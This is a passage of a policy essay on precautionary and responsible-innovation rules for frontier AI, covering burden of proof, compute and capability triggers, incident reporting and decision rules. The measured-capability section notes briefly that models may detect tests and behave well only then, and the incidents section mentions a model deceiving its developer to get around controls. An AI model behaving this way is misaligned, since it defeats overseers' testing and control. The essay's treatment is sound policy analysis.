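# Precautionary and Responsible-Innovation Rules for Frontier AI

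## What precautionary and responsible-innovation rules require

A precautionary rule restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. Such rules developed in environmental and health law, where governments apply them to pesticides, medicines and genetically modified crops. Responsible innovation is a newer and broader idea from research policy. Its advocates want developers and funders to consider, while a technology is still being developed, what it is for, whom it will affect and whether those people want it. Governments could apply either approach to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main texts of both traditions were written with other technologies in mind, so they sometimes fit frontier models imperfectly.

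A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer sets these numbers through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, code and images, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the weights until the model predicts such material well. Further training steers the model towards useful answers and away from some dangerous ones. The developer does not program the model's abilities directly and has to discover them by testing, which can miss abilities the model has. The model's uses are also open-ended. A drug company submits a medicine to its regulator as a treatment for a named disease, whereas a single frontier model may draft contracts, find security flaws in software and explain laboratory procedures.

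### The precautionary principle in its own texts

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The demand is modest because it is limited to such threats and measures, and each state acts only according to its capabilities. A government breaches the principle if it does nothing because scientists still disagree, but not if it does nothing because the remedy is too expensive.

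In 1998, about 35 North Americans and Europeans who worked in science, law, government and environmental campaigning met at the Wingspread conference and produced a more demanding text. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It drops the words "serious or irreversible" and the test of cost-effectiveness. The participants also placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and asked for an open and democratic process that involves the people who may be affected and examines every alternative, including not going ahead. The statement is not binding, since its signatories spoke only for themselves.

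The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how to apply the principle in the European Union. Officials can invoke it only when someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to settle how large the risk is. An unsupported worry is therefore not enough, but the view of a minority of scientists can be, provided they are credible. The Commission calls the decision whether to act "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Possible responses include a ban, a research programme, a public warning and a considered decision to do nothing.

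Any measure must then satisfy the ordinary principles of risk regulation:

- It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. It should not aim at zero risk, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible answer.
- It must treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with measures already in force in similar fields.
- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, over the long and the short term. The comparison takes in public acceptability as well as money, and the protection of health weighs more than economic considerations.
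- The measure is provisional. It stands while the evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high, and officials must revise it as knowledge grows.

In the last condition, the Commission tied the review to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, so a restriction can last as long as the uncertainty does. It added, in discussing the trade rules on food safety and animal and plant health, that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in getting the scientific answers. This duty falls on the regulator and matters a good deal if newer models overtake the one under review within months.

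The Commission also had in mind a particular range of harms, those to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. That range clearly covers a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but not one that might help someone rob a bank or put translators out of work. A legislature that wanted precaution against those last two harms would be extending the principle. Precaution is also not purely European. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) found that neither was more precautionary overall, and that the differences depended more on the particular risk than on the regulatory system.

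### Three versions of the principle

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different claims in mind. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) noted that no definition is universally accepted, and that interpretations differ mainly in how much uncertainty should prompt the authorities to act. For AI, it is enough to distinguish three versions, from weakest to strongest.

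The weakest version of the precautionary principle holds that *uncertainty does not excuse inaction*. This is the natural reading of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an interpretation on which Principle 15 rules out only one argument for waiting, namely that we are not sure.

The middle version is that *uncertainty justifies action*. The European Court of Justice applied it in 1998, when it upheld the export ban on British beef during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis. It ruled that the institutions could protect the public without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk were fully apparent. The ruling permitted action, whereas the Wingspread Statement comes close to requiring it, since under its wording precautionary measures "should be taken".

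The strongest version requires the developer to prove safety. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must supply the evidence and loses if it is not good enough. How good the evidence has to be is a separate question, called the standard of proof. The strong version requires proof up to some threshold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so how strict it is depends on where a legislature sets that threshold. Critics sometimes mistakenly suppose that it demands certainty, which no developer could supply.

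The strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires producers to prove safety, is already EU law for some products. The European Commission explained that legislators treat medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the business that wants to sell them shows scientifically that they are not. In most cases, though, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate that a product on the market is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the policy. Authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule. A government could therefore follow the precautionary principle, as the EU understands it, without asking an AI company to prove that its model is safe. Anyone who wants that requirement for frontier models has to argue for it separately.

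Suppose a company's tests of a finished model suggest, but don't prove, that it could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Under the weakest version, the regulator may not dismiss this evidence just because it is inconclusive, but may still decide that every available restriction is too burdensome. Under the middle version, the evidence is enough to justify restricting the model, for instance by requiring filters on biological questions. Both versions let the company release the model unless the regulator intervenes. The strongest version prohibits release until the company makes a sufficient case for it, probably in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the tests remain inconclusive for a year, the model may well be released under either of the first two versions but not under the third.

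This is why the strong version attracts most of the criticism. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called it "literally paralyzing" because inaction carries risks too. Sachs replied that it only requires those who create a risk to research and justify it.

### Responsible innovation

Advocates of responsible innovation care about more than safety. René von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, started from an imbalance in existing law. A firm must meet requirements for efficacy, quality and safety before it can sell a product, so the state has formal procedures for weighing risks, but it has none for weighing benefits. If people buy the product, that is taken as proof that it does good, and nobody is responsible for asking whether the technology was worth developing.

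Von Schomberg, who worked at the European Commission but wrote in his own name, defined responsible research and innovation as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive" as they consider whether the innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In his account, an innovation is *acceptable* if it complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to privacy, and meets the level of safety that the EU has set. It is *sustainable* if it contributes to sustainable development in its economic, social and environmental dimensions. It is *socially desirable* if it serves the aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

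He relied on the Treaty because citizens of a modern society do not share one idea of the good life, while the Treaty's aims at least have democratic agreement. This is sensible, but it does not settle what to do when those aims conflict. The passages he quoted list both a highly competitive economy and full employment, and a frontier model could easily advance one while harming the other. A country outside the EU would also need a different list of aims.

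Von Schomberg's case studies show the kind of failure he wanted to prevent. The Netherlands spent 300 million euros over 15 years on an electronic patient record system, then abandoned it in 2011 after the senate voted it down over privacy problems that the project had taken up only very late. Genetically modified soya reached the port of Rotterdam in 1996, after regulators had considered only safety, not the wider social and agricultural setting. Environmental groups rejected it outright, and by 1998 Europe had a de facto moratorium. Von Schomberg believed that earlier engagement would have made the patient record system more successful. That is plausible for the privacy problems, which better design might have solved, but a handful of failures cannot show how often early consultation works. One of his own examples suggests that consultation can also have a downside. The chemical company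 BASF won authorisation for a genetically modified potato in 2010, consulted campaign groups at length, and announced in 2012 that it would not market it. He counted this as responsible conduct, though a farmer who wanted the potato might have disagreed.

Von Schomberg's definition describes what the process is for. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), described what an organisation would have to do, under four headings that have since become standard:

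- **Anticipation** is the habit of asking "what if?" in a systematic way, so as to explore a range of possible effects and not to predict a single one.
- **Reflexivity** is an organisation's scrutiny of its own aims and assumptions, including the commercial ones.
- **Inclusion** brings members of the public and affected groups into the discussion early enough to matter.
- **Responsiveness** is the capacity to change course, or to stop, in the light of what the other three turn up.

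Responsiveness is the most important requirement. An AI company could commission scenarios, hold citizens' panels and publish candid reflections on its motives, and still release exactly the model it had planned. A rule that required only those three steps could therefore produce many documents without affecting what the company releases.

The two traditions overlap. The Wingspread participants wanted affected people included in decisions, and von Schomberg listed a lack of precaution among his four kinds of irresponsible innovation. But they lead a regulator to different questions about the same model. Suppose a company wants to sell a model as a cheap replacement for customer-service staff, and thorough tests find no meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks and no other serious danger. These results would satisfy a regulator applying a precautionary rule, which requires only that the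 model be safe enough. Under a responsible-innovation rule, the regulator also has to ask who wants the model and for what. Employers want it, the staff may not, and customers might or might not. An understaffed hospital might welcome the same model for handling appointments. A social-impact assessment, which studies such effects before the decision, can set out these interests, but it has no passing standard comparable to a safety threshold.

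### The Collingridge dilemma

Both traditions try to deal with a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and still cheap to change, society knows too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects are hard to predict early and why the technology is hard to control later. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only once people have built them into products, used them on a large scale and adjusted their behaviour around them. By then, some groups also have an interest in keeping the technology. Asbestos is the standard example. By the time scientists had established the link to lung disease, it was often too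 late to prevent the damage, and von Schomberg cited an estimate of 400,000 deaths in Europe alone. Benefits can be as hard to foresee as harms. Microsoft sold its Kinect motion sensor for home video games and did not foresee that surgeons would later adapt it for keyhole operations. A panel that judged the Kinect's social value before its launch would have considered only its use in games.

Precaution addresses the first half of the dilemma by accepting that the state must sometimes act on poor information, while it is still easy to act. Responsible innovation tries to improve the information by looking ahead earlier and consulting more people, and to keep the direction of development open for longer. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reread Collingridge's work with responsible innovation in mind. Collingridge himself put much of his hope in decisions that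 people can easily correct if they prove wrong, an approach that does not depend on accurate forecasts.

The opposite default is called permissionless innovation. Its advocates, including the American policy writer Adam Thierer, place the burden of proof on critics. They hold that developers should be free to experiment unless someone can make a convincing case that serious harm would follow, and that courts, competition and later regulation can deal with most problems as they arise.

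That default looks best where mistakes are easy to undo. Supporters of light regulation recognise that some are not. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), for example, describes the dilemma as the extreme difficulty of getting genies back into their bottles. How hard it is to withdraw a frontier model depends on how widely it has been distributed.

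### The steps at which a rule could bite

A model reaches outside users in steps, and a rule could apply at any of them. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it, so it begins at the third step in the table. Internal deployment means the company's use of its own model, including for AI research, before release or without it.

| Step | Who can use the model | What a rule could require | What the developer can still undo |
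|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No one, apart from staff who test unfinished versions | Notice to the government, secure storage of the weights, pauses for testing | Nearly everything: the developer can stop the run or delete the weights |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | Tests before use, monitoring, limits on the tasks | Further use, but not the work already done with the model |
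| Limited access | Chosen outsiders, such as testers or selected customers | Conditions on who gets access and for what purpose | Access, account by account |
| General release as a service | Anyone who signs up | Approval beforehand, filters, reports of incidents | Access for everyone, at a growing cost to those who have come to depend on it |
| Publication of weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Approval beforehand | Nothing, once others have made copies |

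Not every model goes through all five. A company may keep a model for its own use indefinitely or publish the weights on the day it announces the model.

Choosing a trigger, the condition that brings a model under a rule, raises Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. Before training starts, the regulator can know how much computing power the developer plans to use, but nobody can measure the model's abilities, so the trigger has to rely on a crude proxy. A trigger based on measured capability uses better information, but by then the model exists, a thief could copy its weights, and staff may already be using it. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover training or internal use.

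Rio's phrase about "serious or irreversible damage" applies most directly to the last step, releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. When a company runs its model as a service, it can add a filter, close an abusive account or withdraw the model on the day a problem comes to light. With an open-weight model, it can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it where no one is watching. The same freedoms let university researchers examine the model and small firms adapt it without asking the developer for permission, so refusing to allow publication has real drawbacks. Still, a regulator who accepted a company's word at general release could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before the parameters are published.

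## When uncertainty justifies precaution

Every new frontier model carries some uncertainty, so a precautionary rule needs a threshold for deciding which models warrant concern. When a model crosses it, the regulator may only require scrutiny, meaning that the developer must test the model and report the results, or may stop its release. Fairly weak evidence can justify scrutiny, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm a missed danger could cause. To stop a release, a regulator needs better evidence and a reason why a possible catastrophe should outweigh much more likely benefits.

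### Computing power

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on the amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (each roughly one addition or multiplication). Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its measured abilities or the number of businesses that use it.

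California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must meet further requirements, chiefly publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York uses the same computing threshold, and Illinois has since passed its own law. All three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A developer above California's threshold must publish documents but does not need permission to release its model.

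A model can exceed the European compute threshold without reaching the Californian one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls between the two thresholds.

Training computation is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company can calculate it before training starts and an official can check it without understanding the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and it gets rougher as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would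 take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. California partly allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

A computing threshold also misses small models trained to imitate larger ones, and specialised models trained on biological data. It does not count the computation a model uses after training, when it may work on one problem for hours. But it does cover a very large model even if the developer has kept the dangerous material out of the training data. California's revenue test leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale avoids the heavier duties however much computation it uses.

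### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes capability thresholds among the elements it identifies across the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes them as the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.

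Developers need more than a test score to decide whether a model has reached a threshold that calls for precaution. Under METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample for companies to adapt, they also consider how an attack might unfold, how large the harm could be and how probable it is. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reasonably disagree about whether their models had reached the threshold.

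Tests can miss a dangerous ability because nobody looked for it or because users later give the model better tools than the testers had. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass without being safe. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A model may answer difficult exam questions about viruses and still give an amateur no more practical help than a textbook would.

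Even a good test will flag many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 10 models in 200 are dangerous, and that a test catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the other 190. It would flag 28 models in total, 19 of them harmless. That is tolerable if a flag leads to further tests, but much less so if it stops the release.

Lawmakers have begun to address loss of control over AI systems, but inspectors still need a way to recognise it before it happens. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that loss of control already appears in SB 53, in a US Senate bill and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement, or cyber and weapons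 capabilities.

The US government is developing its own measurements of cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified assessment of what models can do, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test and avoids giving attackers a list of useful skills, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the government's threshold is sensible. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", an objection that would also apply to a secret threshold.

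### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal of November 2026, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with a common scale. Its premise is that developers now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

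The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both are good precedents for matching safeguards to danger. Laboratories that handle the same virus follow much the same rules, whoever owns them, and the rules become stricter in steps as the danger increases. A single threshold instead treats a model just below it as harmless and one just above it as dangerous.

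The precedents are less helpful on how to assign a hazard level. Officials can classify a known virus because they know how it spreads, how often it kills and whether doctors can treat it. For a nuclear facility, they can start from the amount of radioactive material on site. Nobody can measure a frontier model's hazard in a similar way, so its level would still depend on capability tests, and errors in those tests would carry over into the classification. A model's level might also rise after release if someone connects it to new tools. The proposal does not define the levels, so the agencies would have six months to settle questions that specialists have not yet resolved.

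A scale for national security would also leave out many harms. METR's sample framework covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the November proposal omits manipulation. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) relays the broader criticism that regulating by risk can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify. It is much harder to imagine numbered levels for a model that makes people lonelier or weakens their trust in the news than for one that helps with a pathogen.

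### Incidents

Regulators can also wait for something to go wrong, and many of the 2026 proposals followed such events. In July, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the department considered too dangerous. OpenAI had disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident days earlier. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts showed the need for binding federal standards, with independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

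Incidents are valuable evidence because they show what a model did in real conditions, which tests only partly reproduce. A rule triggered by incidents is more precautionary if it also counts near misses. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the law's definition mostly covers events that have already caused harm. Harm isn't required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

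*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four separate triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, according to the House's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary still found a mismatch between knowledge and power: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

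The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California uses the same figures and requires the harm to come from a single incident, so its definition would exclude a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, even though they would cost the victims $2 billion.

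The weakness of an incident trigger is that the first serious incident may be the catastrophe itself. This matters more for engineered pathogens than for fraud, where early cases are likely to be small. Human error can also set off an incident trigger. If engineers leave a test network open to the internet, a fairly ordinary model may end up acting outside it, and the fault is largely theirs. A regulator who stopped a model after every report would soon receive fewer reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compulsory regime for incidents after deployment, comparing frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Such a regime makes sense as a complement to testing before deployment, but it cannot replace that testing for irreversible harms.

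A workable rule would probably combine these triggers. Regulators can use computing power to identify the models that need testing, test results to justify holding a model back, and incidents to reopen decisions that turned out to be wrong. They would still have to decide how much risk to accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in British policy.

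### Expected value and the worst case

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to hold back the finished model discussed earlier, whose tests are worrying but inconclusive. We can illustrate the choice with invented values. Releasing the model gains 1 if all goes well and loses 100 if it leads to a catastrophe. Holding it back leaves things as they are, at 0.

The expected value of release is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value is:

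(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

This is above zero only if *p* is less than 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe after release | Expected value of release | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.99 | Release |
| 0.5% | +0.50 | Release |
| 1% | −0.01 | Hold, by a hair |
| 5% | −4.05 | Hold |

If the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, they differ by a factor of 500 and fall on both sides of the threshold for release. The regulator could average them, but the result would depend heavily on which experts it consulted. With nine experts at 0.01% and one at 5%, the average is about 0.5%, which favours release. With eight at 0.01% and two at 5%, it is just above 1%, which favours holding. The result also depends on the method of averaging. If the experts split evenly between 0.01% and 5%, the ordinary average is 2.5%, while the geometric average, which some forecasters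 prefer for probabilities that differ this widely, is about 0.2%.

Supporters of expected value could fairly reply that a regulator must act on some probability, explicitly or not, and had better choose it openly. But choosing a number openly doesn't make it reliable. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither a record of similar past events nor a well-tested theory to work from. This objection has less force for narrower dangers, such as theft by computer, where there are past cases to study.

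Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not require probabilities. The worst outcome of release is −100 and the worst outcome of holding is 0, so holding is the maximin choice. It would still be the choice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if a successful release gained 90 instead of 1. Using maximin therefore needs some justification, because it ignores both the probabilities and the size of the potential gains.

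Maximin also gives no reason to hold the model back if doing so could turn out as badly as releasing it. Suppose the model would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, and while the regulator holds it back, criminals use another company's model to find the flaws first. If the resulting disaster also causes a loss of 100, the two worst outcomes are equal and maximin favors neither option. If the loss is 150, maximin favors release.

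Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Applied to every risk, it forbids release, but it also forbids regulation that prevents release, since both may do serious harm. One of his examples is drug approval. A government that requires extensive tests protects patients from dangerous drugs but leaves others exposed to illnesses that a delayed drug would have treated.

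Expected value works better here than maximin. If holding has a chance *q* of costing 100, then holding is better only when *p* is greater than (1 + 100*q*)/101. When *q* is 1%, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe from release rises from about 1% to about 2%. The regulator therefore has to estimate how much more likely a catastrophe is with the model than without it.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) describes a rule between the two, for a person who cannot settle on one probability and so considers a range. The person calculates each option's expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest result. If the chance of catastrophe is at most 5% after release and at most 1% after holding, release scores −4.05 and holding scores −1, so the person holds. Unlike plain maximin, this rule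 gives a remote disaster less weight than a likely one. The regulator still has to decide which estimates belong in the range, and one expert's unusually high estimate can change the answer by widening it.

### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by restricting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrowed three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added one of his own. Maximin is reasonable, on this account, if:

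- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the alternatives to maximin include outcomes they could not accept
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

The hypothetical release meets the condition about probabilities because the estimates differ 500-fold. A catastrophe that killed thousands would also count as unacceptable, though a wave of minor fraud would not. A trigger helps with the remaining requirement, that the threat be realistic. If tests show that the model can guide an amateur through the hard steps of making a virus, the regulator has evidence that the disaster could happen. A large training run alone is much weaker evidence, which is another reason to use computing thresholds for scrutiny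 and not for stopping releases.

The condition about gains is harder to meet, although the example makes it look easy by setting the gain at only 1 and the possible loss at 100. Real users may care a great deal about a better model, especially if it could speed up research on a disease they have. However, while the regulator holds the model back, they lose only the difference between it and the best model already on sale. Gardiner's condition seems plausible for a model that modestly improves office work, but much less plausible for one with a large advantage in medicine.

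Gardiner's realism condition also answers part of Sunstein's objection, because the harms of holding back a model must be realistic too. It is often hard to see how delaying a slightly better chatbot by three months could realistically cause a catastrophe. The harm in the hospital example is more realistic, because attackers already exist and could use other models. In such a case, releasing the model and holding it back both have a realistic and unacceptable outcome, so maximin does not help choose between them.

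Daniel Steel reached a similar result in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

To apply Steel's test, the regulator has to state the principle precisely. Suppose it reads: "If there is a scientifically credible way for an action to cause mass deaths, do not take that action." If tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the principle rules out release. The regulator must then apply the same principle to withholding the model. If there is no scientifically credible way for the delay to cause mass deaths, withholding the model is consistent with the principle, and Sunstein's paralysis does not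 arise. If there is one, this version of the principle cannot justify the delay, and the regulator has to look for another precaution or state the principle differently.

Steel's efficiency criterion then favours the least burdensome precaution that works. If filters on biological questions would remove the danger, the regulator should require them and allow the model to be sold with them. Users can remove filters from an open-weight model, so the best choice there may be to delay publication of the weights while allowing access through the company's own service. But Steel's framework relies on the regulator to judge what is credible, and people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about that.

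Sunstein himself came to support precaution against catastrophic risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed narrower precautionary principles for irreversible harm and for catastrophic harm, and asked regulators to also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. But he thought it might make sense where the worst cases are very bad and regulators cannot assign probabilities to them.

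However, Sunstein added that a regulator who eliminates the worst case may also eliminate a "miracle", his term for an extraordinarily large benefit with a low or unknown probability. Many supporters of frontier AI believe that it offers such a miracle. If the gain from release in the example could be 10,000 instead of 1, even a 5% chance of losing 100 would look like a good bet to anyone who gave the miracle a reasonable probability. Sunstein's later view therefore supports holding back a model with modest benefits and a credible path to catastrophe. It gives no clear answer for a model that might cause a pandemic and might also cure cancer. In that case, the regulator would have to ask whether releasing this particular model would bring the cure closer.

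### How long to wait for evidence

Better evidence would make all these arguments easier, so a regulator may be tempted to wait for it. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The first and second editions both treat this as a choice between errors and do not recommend a general answer.

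The report also describes how, in 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They acted on the middle version of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty justifies action, without withholding the models. This is some evidence that precaution need not be very expensive, at least where the developer controls the service.

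Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. The available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they occur. They also noted that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

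The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic, but it is little help in judging whether a particular claim about AI is true. People have also raised alarms about technologies that turned out to be fairly safe. Casper and his co-authors recommend that regulation aim first to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals to that end, but they do not conclude that governments should restrict models on thin evidence. This fits the distinction between scrutiny and holding. A company that refuses to let anyone test its model should not benefit from the resulting lack of proof, although how much testing is enough is a further question.

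AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) raises a different objection to precaution, which more evidence about a model would not remove. It argues that traditional risk frameworks suit generative models badly and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation works well for a model that a bank uses to approve loans, because the bank is a known institution with its own regulator. It works less well for a criminal who uses the same model to plan an attack, because there is no application to inspect and nobody to hold a licence.

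Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that governments should prefer resilience, meaning steps taken before harm occurs that help society limit the damage when it does. One of their examples is fraudulent email. A model that writes a persuasive message usually lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so restricting the model is a poor defence. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they work regardless of which model the thief used.

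They also think that attempts to keep powerful models in few hands can make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies, one failure affects everyone, and fewer outsiders can study the technology or build defences with it. Resilience is also useful under almost any view of the risk. A hospital with secure software is safer whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%, so the government can act without first settling the experts' dispute.

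Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks and monitor failures, which brings them close to Casper and his colleagues in practice. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is poor, and much of that disagreement is about the speed of change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". If the committee is right, some defences will not be ready in time.

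Whether resilience can replace precaution probably depends on the danger. Banks can refund stolen money and engineers can repair most software, so for fraud and routine hacking, resilience is a strong alternative to holding a model back. Defence against an engineered virus would require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. A government that has these defences can safely release a worrying model sooner. If it has only promised them, it still has to decide whether to hold the model back, and it cannot count them as a reason to release the model now.

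## Who must prove what, and with what evidence

The tests a regulator asks for will often produce results that two reasonable people read differently, and the burden of proof determines whose reading prevails. A legislature has to make four choices about that burden, though people tend to discuss it as one, between the developer and the state. It must decide who produces the evidence, who has to persuade the decision-maker, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens to the model if the evidence is inconclusive.

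### Four choices in one phrase

The developer is usually best placed to produce the evidence, since it has the model, the training records and the staff who know both. It also currently controls who else can see the model and records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry so opaque that checking safety falls largely to the companies themselves, or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product. A law requiring companies to run tests and share the results would reduce this opacity without changing who bears the burden of proof. The regulator might still have to convince a court that a model is dangerous before it could stop the release.

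Who bears the burden of persuasion affects how much evidence exists. If the state has to show danger, a company that tests thoroughly is mostly collecting evidence against itself. Requiring the company to show safety gives it a reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests it expects to pass.

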